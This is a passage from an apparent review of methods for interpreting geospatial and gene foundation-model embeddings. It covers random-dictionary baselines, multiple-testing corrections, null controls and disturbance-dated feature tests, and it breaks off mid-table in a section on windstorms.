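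The frozen dictionary was not a Matryoshka, and a trained dictionary of its own type reached 94 per cent, so training may add a little. On Tessera, though, 97 per cent of the frozen dictionary's features matched at most one concept, compared with 93 per cent for the trained Matryoshka. Trained dictionaries did better on another score, which measures whether the patches that activate a feature look alike, but on AlphaEarth the frozen one achieved 83 to 87 per cent of their gain over a feature that is equally active everywhere.

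The learned directions reconstructed the embeddings far better than random ones. With 16 active features, the frozen dictionary left 22 per cent of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, and the trained one left 2.7 per cent. On Tessera the figures were 47 and 8.4 per cent. However, the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found concepts.

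The frozen dictionary also contained woody-vegetation features. For each of three pairs of climate zones, the team looked in both dictionaries for the woody feature most concentrated there:

| Pair of climate zones | Best trained feature | Best feature with a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical rainforest and monsoon | 96% | 99% |
| Hot semi-arid and tropical savanna | 93% | 98% |
| Subarctic and warm-summer continental | 96% | 99% |

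The random directions did slightly better by this measure, but the trained features did better on the maps. The random dry-savanna feature was active in the Sahel but missed southern Africa, South America and Australia, and the random tropical feature missed the Congo basin. The random features were also active on nearly every pixel of their top patches, while the trained ones varied within a patch, as vegetation features should.

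Benson and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a climate zone a feature covers. This measure would have to count separate regions, such as the number of continents where a feature's patches fall in its climate zone. Counting patches would not work, because every feature contributes exactly 2,000 and more of the random features' patches fall inside the zones.

Results of this kind first came from language models. Korznikov and colleagues froze either an autoencoder's directions or its encoder at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how closely text descriptions fit their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The restricted ones scored 0.69 versus 0.72 at detecting known concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 at targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

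Benson and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues, who gave the language model random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2, and found that the autoencoders' scores hardly changed. Using random model weights removes what the foundation model has learned, while freezing the decoder removes only what the dictionary has learned. Nobody has yet reported a random-weights test for AlphaEarth.

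The same caution applies to a practical use of sparse codes. Benson and colleagues tried to predict where a model of tree height would make large errors by measuring how far each new pixel lay from the training pixels. On AlphaEarth, distances between trained sparse codes ranked the errors better than distances between embeddings in 77 of 88 trials. An untrained random code did so in 75 trials, with a slightly larger median gain than the trained code. On Tessera, the random code achieved only about a third of the trained code's gain, so the learned directions did help there.

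### Reading AlphaEarth's dimensions directly

Other groups have looked for meaning in AlphaEarth's 64 embedding dimensions without an autoencoder. *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* (Rahman, 2026) makes the broadest comparison with physical data, using 12.1 million samples from the contiguous United States and 26 environmental variables. Dimension A57 had a rank correlation of 0.78 with annual precipitation, but it also correlated with leaf area (0.76), humidity as measured by the dew point (0.74) and elevation (−0.70). Precipitation is therefore one of several nearly equal candidates for what A57 represents. Rahman also used a random forest to assign each dimension its main variable, and the results matched the assignments based on correlation for only 11 of the 64 dimensions.

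Statistical significance doesn't help choose between them. With a million samples treated as independent, even a correlation of 0.004 has a *p*-value below 0.001, and Rahman notes that every nonzero correlation passed that threshold.

Rahman tested whether the relations carry over to new places. The samples lie about 2.75 kilometres apart, so a random split puts close neighbours of most test points in the training data, and a model can score well by memorising local patterns. Rahman instead divided the country into two-degree blocks and kept each block wholly in training or testing. The share of variance that a neural network explained fell by only 0.017 on average. This small drop is reassuring, but test blocks usually border training blocks and are only about 220 kilometres across, well short of the 1,240 kilometres over which Benson and colleagues found the dimensions to be correlated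 worldwide.

The dimensions' correlations with the variables also stayed almost the same over seven years. This rules out a fault in one year's data, but it cannot distinguish the effect of rainfall from that of location, since both change little from year to year.

Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, tested whether one label can apply everywhere. They fitted a probe for each variable to the whole country and then to small neighbourhoods of 100 points, and compared the directions. The average cosine similarity between local and national directions was 0.14 for precipitation, 0.21 for temperature and 0.36 for elevation, against 0.10 for random directions. The direction that separates wet states from dry ones is therefore of little use for telling which side of a valley is wetter. Some of the disagreement may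 be noise, because 100 points are few for fitting 64 weights.

In *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026) trained land-cover classifiers in more than 130,000 runs, each separating one of 11 classes from the rest within a small region. For each class, they found the smallest set of embedding dimensions that kept 98 per cent of full performance, from 2 for water to 12 for shrubland. They called dimensions in only one class's set specialists and dimensions in several sets generalists. They take this pattern as evidence that the embedding is organised by function.

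A simple null model casts doubt on that conclusion. If each class's set were chosen at random from the 64 dimensions, with its size unchanged, there would be about 24 specialists, 24 generalists and 16 dimensions in no set. The actual numbers were 20, 23 and 21. Individual pairings may still be real, but the existence of specialists and generalists is not evidence of organisation.

The labels are also easy to make up after the fact. One dimension appeared in the sets for mangroves and for moss and lichen, and the team labelled it "extreme conditions" because both tolerate harsh environments. The team looks first for a property the classes share and, if there is none, for places where the classes occur together. Almost any pair of classes would get a label this way.

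El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, studied 10,383 surveyed plots of farmland in Morocco. They found correlations of about 0.7 between single embedding dimensions and satellite measures of greenness, moisture and radar reflection, which they called associations, not meanings. These measures come from the same satellites as AlphaEarth's input images, so the correlations show that the embedding kept some of its input. Rahman's soil moisture, runoff and evaporation data overlap with AlphaEarth's training in a similar way, because they came from a climate dataset that AlphaEarth had learned to reconstruct.

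The four studies differ in how they dealt with neighbouring places and whether they report a random comparison:

| Study | Neighbouring places | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman | Tested on separate two-degree blocks | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | Compared local with national directions | Random directions |
| Benavides-Martínez and colleagues | Split at random within each region | None |
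| El Moussaoui and colleagues | Split by class, not by location | None |

### Field data

El Moussaoui and colleagues had records collected in person in the fields, which the other studies lacked. They used them to train and test classifiers of crops and irrigation, not to test what a dimension represents. Still, their maps show that a good accuracy score does not guarantee a reliable estimate of land cover. Classifiers based on AlphaEarth and on ordinary satellite reflectance had similar accuracy (0.85 to 0.86), but the first mapped 30 per cent of the area as tree cover and the second 15 per cent.

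Benson and colleagues say that field data are needed to show whether the three woody-vegetation features separate types of vegetation or mainly regions. The most useful sites would be where vegetation changes but climate and region do not. Surveyors who had not seen the activations could record the species, leaf type and height of trees in neighbouring stands. If feature 35 tracks conifers, it should be much more active in a spruce stand than in a birch stand beside it. If it marks the boreal region, it should be about equally active in both.

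Conifer plantations in the southern hemisphere would provide the opposite comparison, with similar trees in a distant region. High activation there would be strong evidence against a purely regional feature. Low activation would be harder to interpret, because the feature might track particular northern species. Either design would need plots in many separate regions, since a hundred plots in one forest are close to a single observation. Fires and clearings with known dates allow a related test, because they change a place's vegetation but not its location.

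## Gene embeddings: 141 hypotheses and the risk of numerology

Comparing a dictionary of 1,024 features with 20 physical quantities gives 20,480 pairs. A pair's p-value is the chance of a match at least as strong as the one observed if the feature and the quantity are unrelated. Even if no feature were related to any quantity, about one pair in twenty, or 1,024 pairs, would have a p-value below 0.05.

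The best of these chance matches can look convincing. For two unrelated quantities measured on $n$ independent objects, the correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of 20,480 such correlations should lie near the level that any one of them has a 1 in 20,480 chance of exceeding. For a normal distribution, counting both positive and negative values, that level is 4.06 standard deviations:

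$$|r|_{\max}\approx\frac{4.06}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

With 1,000 objects this is 0.13. With 50 objects it would be 0.57, but the normal approximation is poor for such a small sample. A standard correction, Fisher's transformation, gives $\tanh(4.06/\sqrt{47})$, or about 0.53. Comparing a whole dictionary with 20 measurements of 50 objects should therefore produce a correlation above 0.5 even if the data are pure noise.

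Combining features raises the correlation expected by chance further. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived a formula for how well the best combination of unrelated variables will correlate with a target. With 1,000 objects, 1,024 features and one target, it gives about 0.10 for the best single feature and about 0.21 for the best combination of five. They also applied a standard selection method to real data on gene activity in 90 people, choosing 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene. The predictions correlated at 0.92 with the true values. With only 90 people, 25 unrelated measurements picked at random would reach about 0.53, and choosing the best 25 raises that a great deal.

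### False-discovery control

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20,480 pairs, a p-value must be below 0.0000024, which requires a correlation of about 0.15 across 1,000 objects or 0.60 across 50. This keeps the chance of any false match below 5 per cent, but it also discards many real but weak relations.

False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

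$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q ,$$

and accepts the first $k$ pairs. Here $q$ is the tolerated share, say 5 per cent. If 205 of the 20,480 pairs have p-values below 0.0005, the procedure accepts them, because chance alone would supply only about 10, or 5 per cent of 205.

This guarantee applies to the average over many datasets, but a researcher usually has only one. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (2025), Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues simulated thousands of biological datasets and shuffled the group labels of real ones, so that any finding would be false. When the measured features were correlated with each other, the procedure correctly reported nothing in more than 95 per cent of the datasets. In the rest, it sometimes reported a fifth of all features, and in data on about 65 chemicals in urine it occasionally reported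 some 85 per cent. If one feature matches by chance, the features correlated with it match too, so a long list of findings does not show that at least some are real.

Sparse features and physical quantities are correlated in this way. Rainfall, humidity and leaf area rise and fall together, so a feature that matches one by accident will probably match all three. (Dependence between neighbouring places is a separate problem, which lowers the effective number of objects.)

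Kanduri and colleagues recommend a stricter variant, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which divides the threshold for $m$ pairs by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, or about 10.5 for 20,480 pairs. In their tests, this made the large false lists rarer and shorter but did not eliminate them. They also suggest repeating the analysis on data without a real effect. For a table of features and measurements, a researcher could give each object the full set of 20 measurements from another object chosen at random. This breaks every link between features and measurements but keeps the correlations among the features and among the measurements. The number of pairs that still pass shows how long a false list can get.

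The count of 20,480 also leaves out choices made before the final comparison. The researcher may have tried several dictionary sizes, activation thresholds or subsets of the objects and kept whichever gave the clearest match. Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, distinguish the local p-value, computed where the data look most unusual, from the global p-value, the chance of finding something that unusual anywhere in the search.

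What "anywhere" covers is partly a matter of judgement. A result that is notable to a student who counts one analysis may be unremarkable to the head of an experiment who counts hundreds. By convention, physicists count the search range of the published analysis, and Grosso and colleagues ask them to state that range explicitly. They add that flexible machine-learning models can fit random fluctuations anywhere in the data, so training one is a search of unknown size. Choosing between sparse autoencoder dictionaries by how well they match a physical quantity is also a search for matches, though training the autoencoders without labels is not.

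### 141 hypotheses about gene embeddings

Most studies don't report how many ideas the researchers tried and dropped, but *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) records them all. Kendiukhov studied scGPT, a foundation model trained on gene activity in single cells. For each gene, he averaged the model's internal vector over many cells from a tissue. He then looked for patterns in how these averaged vectors are arranged, without using a sparse autoencoder.

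A language model ran the search. In one role it wrote and ran an experiment for each hypothesis, and in another it reviewed all the results so far and proposed two to four new hypotheses. It tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds. Many of the hypotheses were that some geometric property of two genes' embeddings, such as the distance between them, helps predict whether published databases list one gene as regulating the other. The score was the gain in AUROC over a baseline. Genes used for testing did not appear in training. The data came from immune tissue and two lung datasets.

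Kendiukhov compared the scores with a series of increasingly demanding nulls:

| Null | What it shuffles | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled features | Each number in the embedding, across genes | The values each number takes |
| Shuffled labels | Which gene pairs count as regulatory | How many pairs do |
| Rewired graph | Which genes are neighbours | How many neighbours each gene has |
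| Matched co-expression | Labels, but only among similar pairs | The link between regulation and co-expression |

Genes that are co-expressed, meaning they tend to be active in the same cells, lie close together in the embedding. Genes that regulate each other are often co-expressed, so distance could predict regulation even if the embedding captured only co-expression. The last null therefore shuffles labels only among pairs with similar co-expression and similar numbers of neighbours. One measure of distance, based on random walks between neighbouring genes, improved the AUROC by 0.017. The improvement fell to 0.008 when co-expression was matched, and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

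The strictest audit applied all the nulls together. For each null, Kendiukhov found the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled versions exceeded, and a result passed only if it beat the highest of these scores.

Of the 141 hypotheses, about 70 clearly failed, 30 were inconclusive and 40 leaned positive. About 27 of the 40 beat the first null Kendiukhov applied, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest audit. Effect size poorly predicted which hypotheses would survive. One of the largest gains in the study, 0.112, beat its nulls in only one of six groups of tests. Another hypothesis had a positive score in all 24 tests, averaging 0.079, but beat its nulls in none of the six groups.

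The 27 positives exceed the 7 or so expected by chance from 141 independent hypotheses at a threshold of 5 per cent. But these hypotheses were far from independent. The language model chose each new one after seeing earlier results on the same data, and nearly all of those after the seventieth built on a single measure of local curvature. Several positives may therefore be versions of one finding.

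None of the nulls corrects for the number of hypotheses, because each tests only whether shuffling could explain a single result. A Bonferroni correction for 141 tests would require p-values below 0.00035. Estimating a p-value that small by counting shuffles takes about 2,800 of them, but Kendiukhov used 20 to 24 per condition for the first null and up to 200 for shuffled labels.

### Loops that rewiring explained

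An early hypothesis was that genes are arranged in loops, which could happen if the model had learned feedback circuits, in which genes regulate one another in a circle. To find loops, Kendiukhov connected genes that were closer together than a threshold distance, then gradually raised the threshold. A loop appears when a ring of genes joins up, and disappears when links across the middle fill it in. The wider the range of thresholds over which a loop lasts, the more clearly the genes form a ring.

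In the first lung dataset, 11 of scGPT's 12 layers had significantly more lasting loops than embeddings with shuffled features. In the other two datasets, all 12 did. But none of the 24 tests comparing the loops with those in rewired graphs was significant.

Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, but the result seems to support nearly the opposite. Rewiring changes which genes are neighbours, so if the loops depended on that, the real graph should have stood out from the rewired ones. It did not, which suggests that a graph with the same number of links per gene would have comparable loops whichever genes it joined. Rewiring also adds links between distant genes, which create new loops, so it may be a hard null for any real arrangement to beat. Either way, the loops are not evidence of feedback circuits, although Kendiukhov still rates them as robust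 in the table of main findings.

His strongest result combined the embedding with a database that records whether each regulator activates or represses its targets. Adding information on how these signs line up with clusters of genes in the embedding raised the AUROC by 0.094, with a positive gain in all 22 tests. The nulls shuffled the signs but kept each regulator's identity. Without this control, some of the gain could have come from the database alone, because the study also used it as a source of known regulatory pairs. Adding more biological annotations raised the gain to as much as 0.134, but with them no group of tests outperformed the nulls.

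### Two models with the same overall shape

Kendiukhov also compared scGPT with Geneformer, a model of the same kind with a different architecture and different training data. The distances between pairs of genes in the two models had a rank correlation of 0.75. After he aligned the two embeddings, the nearest Geneformer neighbour of an scGPT gene was the same gene 72 per cent of the time.

But the alignment used the known pairing of genes. When he tried to recover that pairing, none of 19 methods matched more than 1 per cent of the genes correctly. With about 320 genes, guessing would match 0.3 per cent. The models therefore arrange the genes in a similar overall shape, but that shape is not distinctive enough to identify individual genes.

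*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows a related problem, that two sets of embeddings can be similar even when a proposed map between them is wrong. The paper tested maps from one language model's embeddings to another's, and accepted a map if it predicted held-out embeddings well or if the two sets scored high on a standard measure of similarity. Randomly rotating a correct map ruined its predictions but left the similarity score unchanged, because that score does not depend on the map. The rule therefore accepted 12 of 20 false maps.

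Kendiukhov regards the agreement between scGPT and Geneformer as the best evidence that the geometry reflects biology, because the two models were trained independently. But he computed both sets of embeddings from the same tissues. Co-expression in those cells, or a fault in their laboratory processing, could give both sets a similar geometry.

In the strictest audit, the results depended on the tissue. The average result exceeded the highest null by 0.012 in immune tissue but fell below it by 0.008 in the first lung dataset and by 0.023 in the second. Immune cells may have more sharply separated gene programmes, or the databases may cover immune genes better. The second lung dataset is the study's closest equivalent to a test on new data, because Kendiukhov did not use it to tune any settings, and the average result did worst there.

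### Real effects with misleading names

Corrections for multiple testing protect against chance matches, but not against real matches that are weak evidence of what a feature mainly represents. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) shows that such matches can occur even in a randomised trial, where chance alone decides which subjects receive a treatment, so nuisance variables cannot differ systematically between the groups.

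They consider a trial recorded in images or video, whose effects nobody has specified in advance. A foundation model embeds the recordings, a sparse autoencoder extracts features from the embeddings, and a statistical test checks whether each feature's average differs between treated and untreated subjects. The results are hard to interpret because a feature rarely tracks only one thing. If the treatment makes ants groom more, a feature that mainly tracks body position may also rise slightly.

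Suppose the treatment raises the grooming feature by one standard deviation and many impure features by a tenth of a standard deviation. With $n$ subjects split evenly between the groups, the test statistic for an impure feature averages $0.1\sqrt{n}/2$. After a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 features, the statistic must reach 4.06 to be significant. With 500 subjects it averages 1.1, and few impure features pass. The average reaches the threshold with 6,600 subjects and rises to 7.1 with 20,000, when almost all of them pass.

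Mencattini and colleagues prove that as a trial grows or its effect gets stronger, the tests will eventually flag every feature that carries a trace of the effect. The list therefore becomes less useful, which they call the paradox of exploratory causal inference. Bonferroni correction cannot prevent this, because the flagged differences are real.

Their procedure, Neural Effect Search, finds effects one at a time:

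1. Test every feature, with a Bonferroni correction.
2. Keep the significant feature with the largest effect.
3. Test the others again among subjects with similar values of that feature, so that its effect no longer shows up in them.
4. Repeat until no remaining feature is significant.

In a large enough trial, the procedure returns one feature for each true effect, provided the dictionary already separates the effects fairly well. That is a strong assumption given how much dictionaries change between training runs. The third step can also create spurious differences, because it compares subjects with similar values of something the treatment has changed. The proof requires this distortion to stay small.

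The team first tested the procedure on photographs of faces. They invented a trial with two known effects and used visible attributes, such as hats and glasses, to stand in for its variables. As the trial grew, standard tests returned more and more irrelevant features, while Neural Effect Search mostly avoided them. Even when given the number of effects, the standard methods tended to find the stronger one and then select another feature related to it.

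They then applied the procedure to a real experiment with 44 videos of ants, some of them exposed to a substance that might affect their social behaviour. Out of 4,608 features, it returned two. One tracked grooming, and biologists who labelled the videos by hand had already found that grooming changed. This feature detected grooming better than any other, but still weakly, with an F1 score of 0.40 out of 1. The other tracked a coloured mark on the background. With so few videos, the mark happened to appear more often with one treatment.

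The substance cannot have coloured the background, so one of the two results is not evidence about the ants. Mencattini and colleagues consider it a strength that the method reports such imbalances and leaves experts to dismiss them. That worked here because anyone watching the clips could recognise a coloured mark, but a subtler difference in lighting might have been mistaken for behaviour. The team also omitted the Bonferroni correction because the sample was small. At a threshold of 5 per cent, 4,608 unrelated features would produce about 230 false positives in a single round, so the two features are best treated as candidates.

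### Knockoff features

Another way to handle correlated features is to give each one a synthetic counterpart, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but are generated without using the quantity of interest. A model then predicts that quantity from the originals and knockoffs together. If an original adds no information beyond what the other features provide, its knockoff is as likely as the original to be the more useful predictor.

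Let $W_j$ be the weight the model gives to feature $j$ minus the weight it gives to its knockoff, ignoring signs. Useless features have positive and negative $W$ equally often, so the number below $-t$ estimates how many useless features lie above $t$. The method accepts every feature with $W_j\ge t$, choosing the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q .$$

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this method to a small language model and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, looking for features related to whether a review is positive. With $q$ set to 10 per cent, the method kept 129 of 512 features. By the formula, at most 11 features lost to their knockoffs by at least the margin required for acceptance.

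Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry relevant information and the rest do not. But a relevant feature can fail the test if its effect is too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. The finding that a quarter are relevant also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the original features. He generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but sparse activations are usually zero and never negative, so the imitation is rough and the 10 per cent guarantee may not hold. He had also kept only the 512 of 32,768 features with the highest average activation, which would remove most of the rare features that a search for unknown concepts is meant to find.

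Even perfect knockoffs would test only for association, so a feature that tracks a nuisance variable could beat its knockoff easily. A good result also wouldn't predict what happens when someone changes the feature inside the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves this for association scores in general.

### Running the search where the claim is false

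All these corrections estimate how often a method succeeds when there is nothing to find. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that researchers should measure this directly. Let $C$ be a convincing result and $T$ the claim that it is meant to support. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda=\frac{\Pr(C\mid T)}{\Pr(C\mid \text{not }T)} .$$

One of their examples is reconstructing what a person saw from a brain scan. An image generator produces realistic pictures whether or not the scan contributed anything. If a picture looks convincing 95 per cent of the time when the method works and 90 per cent when it does not, the ratio of the two rates is only 1.06. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick the true image out of 100. If a working method succeeds 90 per cent of the time and guessing succeeds 1 per cent, the ratio is 90. Judging a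 feature by whether its top images look alike is weak in the same way as the first test, because features of untrained or random models can also look coherent.

A hidden search weakens even the harder test. If researchers try 20 independent analyses and report only the best, the chance of at least one false success is $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18 per cent, and the ratio falls from 90 to about 5. If one candidate in 20 is real, this search lowers the chance that a convincing result is right from 83 to 21 per cent. With 69 analyses, the chance of at least one false success reaches 50 per cent.

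To measure the denominator, researchers would run the whole pipeline, including the rule for choosing what to report, on data where the claim is false. Shuffling the data only at the last step would miss the earlier choices. Particle physicists already do something similar. In a search at the Tevatron collider described by Grosso and colleagues, physicists examined 5,036 distributions and compared the most unusual result with those from the same procedure on simulated data without new particles. The main obstacle for machine learning is the computation required, since each repetition may mean training a model again.

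Kendiukhov's nulls measure this denominator for one hypothesis at a time. Because a language model ran his search, someone could also rerun the whole search on shuffled embeddings, let the model choose its own hypotheses for 52 rounds, and count how many it would report as positive. If that count were close to 27, the original 27 positives would mean little. Kendiukhov does not report such a run.

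The false-success rate would depend on how the claim was made false. A pipeline may almost never succeed on shuffled features but often succeed on null data that preserve co-expression, so a low rate means little without a description of the null. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows that a test can reject every null and still accept doubtful candidates. Its example is a common rule for naming features in language models, which rejected all 16 meaningless features tried. Removing a feature that the rule accepted had the expected effect on the named concept in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for similar features with other names. The rule was informative, but over half the names lacked this support. Some of them may have lacked it because of the removal test itself, which could not be validated in two of the four model layers.

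### Numerology and new data

Numerology is reading meaning into numerical matches that a large enough search would produce anyway. In 1951 the measured ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's was 1836.12 ± 0.05. That year the physicist Friedrich Lenz published a two-sentence note pointing out that this ratio equals $6\pi^5$, but he did not mention how many other expressions he had tried.

In *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016) estimated how many numbers such a search would match. They combined three numbers from a list of 14, including the digits 1 to 9, π and *e*, using two of seven operations. The resulting 134,456 expressions matched about 1.2 per cent of all five-digit numbers, so Lenz's match is mildly surprising. With a longer list of mathematical constants, the expressions matched 42 per cent, which would make his match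 hardly surprising.

Better measurements have since shown that the proton-to-electron mass ratio is not equal to $6\pi^5$. The best value as of 2015 was 1836.152672, while $6\pi^5$ is 1836.118109. The gap is about 46,000 times the uncertainty of the 2015 value.

But a match of this kind can also be real. The law for the total heat radiated by a black body contains the number 40.8026, which matches $2\pi^5/15$ to four decimal places. Amir and colleagues point out that Planck's theory yields exactly this expression. Someone who found the expression by trying combinations of constants would have had a correct hypothesis, but couldn't have known that from the match alone.

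A match found by search is therefore a legitimate hypothesis, provided that the researcher accounts for the search and tests the match on data not used in it. Kamitani and Shirakawa also accept exploration, and object only when researchers present its results as confirmation.

Testing on new data also makes a true correlation easier to detect. In the search through 20,480 pairs with 1,000 objects, a correlation had to reach 0.15 to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. If a researcher tests only the ten strongest pairs on 1,000 new objects, the correction covers ten tests and the threshold falls to 0.09. A true correlation of 0.15 would pass the first test about half the time and, if it made the shortlist, would pass the second about 97 per cent of the time. Researchers have to fix the features, their proposed meanings and the thresholds before anyone looks at the new objects,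 which is the purpose of pre-registration.

Physicists have seen strong results fail this test. Two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, both recorded an excess of photon pairs at about 750 GeV, with local significances of 3.9 and 3.4 standard deviations. The excess disappeared when the experiments collected more data (*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics*, 2019).

Testing a pattern on new objects from the same source can only rule out chance. Checking more genes against the same databases, for example, would repeat any bias towards well-studied genes, a limitation Kendiukhov names. A stronger test would be to use his gene patterns to predict which genes change expression when a regulator whose targets no database lists is switched off, and then do the experiment.

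## Fires and clearings: testing features against dated events

A fire changes the vegetation on a piece of land but not its position, soil or climate. Comparing the same pixels before and after a fire therefore holds constant the main nuisance variables behind the matches with climate maps. *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (Young and Keshav, 2026) uses this comparison to test features from Tessera and AlphaEarth. A feature that tracks fire should become active on burned land only after a mapped fire.

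The "not before" condition matters because land that burns already differs from its surroundings. Stark, Sopasakis and Hall (2026), in *When local gains fail to transfer*, fitted probes to embeddings from the year before four wildfires in Greece and Spain. Probes on Tessera embeddings separated land that later burned from nearby land that did not, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.96. They can only have used conditions that existed before the fire, such as the type of vegetation. A feature could therefore closely match a map of burned land without responding to fire.

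### Selecting features by year

Young and Keshav trained sparse autoencoders region by region on embeddings alone, without any maps or dates of disturbances. The Tessera dictionaries had 1,024 features, with 16 active per pixel. The team divided the land into tiles about 11 kilometres across and calculated, for each feature $j$ and year $y$, the contrast between burned and unburned pixels in the same tile:

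$$c_j(y)=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{burned}}\,z_j(y)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{unburned}}\,z_j(y).$$

The two groups of pixels stay the same in every year, including the years before the fire.

They then screened the features on some of the events. A feature passed if its median contrast across these events:

- exceeded a threshold in the expected window, meaning the year or years in which the event should be visible;
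- stayed below half that threshold in every year before the event;
- was less than half its value in the window from the third year after the event.

Here are four invented features for a fire whose expected window is the following year, with a threshold of 0.10:

| Feature | Two years before | Year before | Fire year | Year after | Three years after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Passes |
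| Q | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Fails: present before the fire |
| R | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Fails: does not fade |
| S | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Fails: fades too early |

Q might track the kind of forest that burned. R and S could track real effects of the fire, but the screen rejects both because it tests for only one pattern over time.

Young and Keshav used the term "family" for the set of features that passed the screening. To score an event not used in the screening, they averaged the family's contrasts for each year and found the year with the highest average. The event counted as correctly dated if that year fell in the expected window. For comparison, they scored the same events with 200 random sets of features, each as large as the family and drawn from the same dictionary.

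For fires in the western United States and boreal Canada, the window was the year after the fire, because burned vegetation there does not regrow in the same season. In the other settings, the window was the year of the event or the year after. The team reports fixing the windows before screening, but a time-stamped registration would give readers more assurance.

### The Dixie Fire

On one tile of the 2021 Dixie Fire in California's northern Sierra Nevada, 32 of the 1,024 features passed the screen. Their average activation separated burned from unburned pixels with an AUROC of 0.914. This score comes from the same tile used to select the features, so it is not a test on new data.

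The same 32 features also peaked in the first year after three other Sierra Nevada fires: North Complex (2020), Caldor (2021) and Mosquito (2022). This is better evidence, because a fault in one year's images could not have produced peaks in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Across the western United States, they correctly dated 184 of 207 large fires (89 per cent), compared with 14 per cent for the median random set.

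Young and Keshav also retrained the dictionary with five seeds. Each time, the screen selected between 25 and 38 features, and these dated 84 to 92 per cent of the western fires correctly. The individual features were much less stable. Their best matches in other dictionaries had a median cosine similarity of 0.63, so more than half would fail the usual threshold of 0.7. But the average direction of each family was nearly the same, with similarities of 0.93 to 0.96. Neeraj and Sarkar's jet-mass features were also more reliable as a group than individually.

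### Events on six continents

The full study covers 3,940 units in 16 settings, 14 with dated disturbances and two with crops. A unit is either one mapped event or all the land in a tile that one kind of disturbance affected in one year. The total appears to include 35 western fires with too few usable pixels to score. The families correctly dated 85 per cent of the 3,703 held-out disturbances, compared with about 30 per cent for the random results, averaging each setting's median weighted by its number of units.

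The table shows some of the best and worst settings. The last column gives the upper end of the range containing 95 per cent of the random sets.

| Setting | Held-out units | Dated correctly | Median random set | Upper end for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landslides after heavy rain, Italy and China | 71 | 100% | 37% | 82% |
| Forest loss, East Asia | 317 | 98% | 46% | 87% |
| Fire, boreal Canada | 309 | 94% | 20% | 52% |
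| Timber harvest, Europe | 826 | 83% | 30% | 53% |
| Fire, Europe | 151 | 67% | 31% | 54% |
| Fire, southeastern Australia | 274 | 62% | 37% | 64% |

Random sets of features often did better than chance. If a peak were equally likely in any of nine years, it would fall within a two-year window 22 per cent of the time. Losing a forest probably changes many features at once, so even a random set will sometimes peak in the right year.

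The Australian result is the weakest. At least 2.5 per cent of the random sets dated those fires as well as the selected family did. The fires burned both before and after the new year, so their expected year is less clear. Nearly all of them also belong to a single fire season, so this test does not show whether the features work in other years.

The count of 71 landslide tiles can also overstate the evidence, because the tiles come from only three rainstorms, one of which supplied the screening tiles too. The reference dates for harvest and forest loss come from satellite maps that record the first year the loss is visible. Young and Keshav acknowledge that such maps may share errors with the embeddings. The landslide maps are more independent because specialists drew them by hand from detailed images.

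Crop rotation provides a test because the same field changes from one year to the next. On a tile in Iowa, the US Department of Agriculture's crop map recorded some pixels as corn in 2020 and soy in 2021. A corn feature was active on 82 per cent of these pixels in 2020 and 5 per cent in 2021, while the share for a soy feature rose from 5 to 83 per cent. Where farmers grew corn in both years, the shares hardly changed. A feature that tracked only soil or location would not have changed with the crop.

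### Three windstorms

Three European windstorms are the sharpest test, because competing explanations predict a peak in different years. Young and Keshav selected 61 features on 12 tiles damaged by Friederike in January 2018. They then examined 23 other tiles from that storm and all the tiles they had for Xavier and Vaia. The expected window covered the year of the storm and the year after, so the peak could fall in either.

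| Storm | Date | Prediction: year of the storm | Prediction: something unusual about 2018 | Prediction: first growing season after the storm | Tiles that peaked in that growing season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | October 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 2018 | 6 of 6 |
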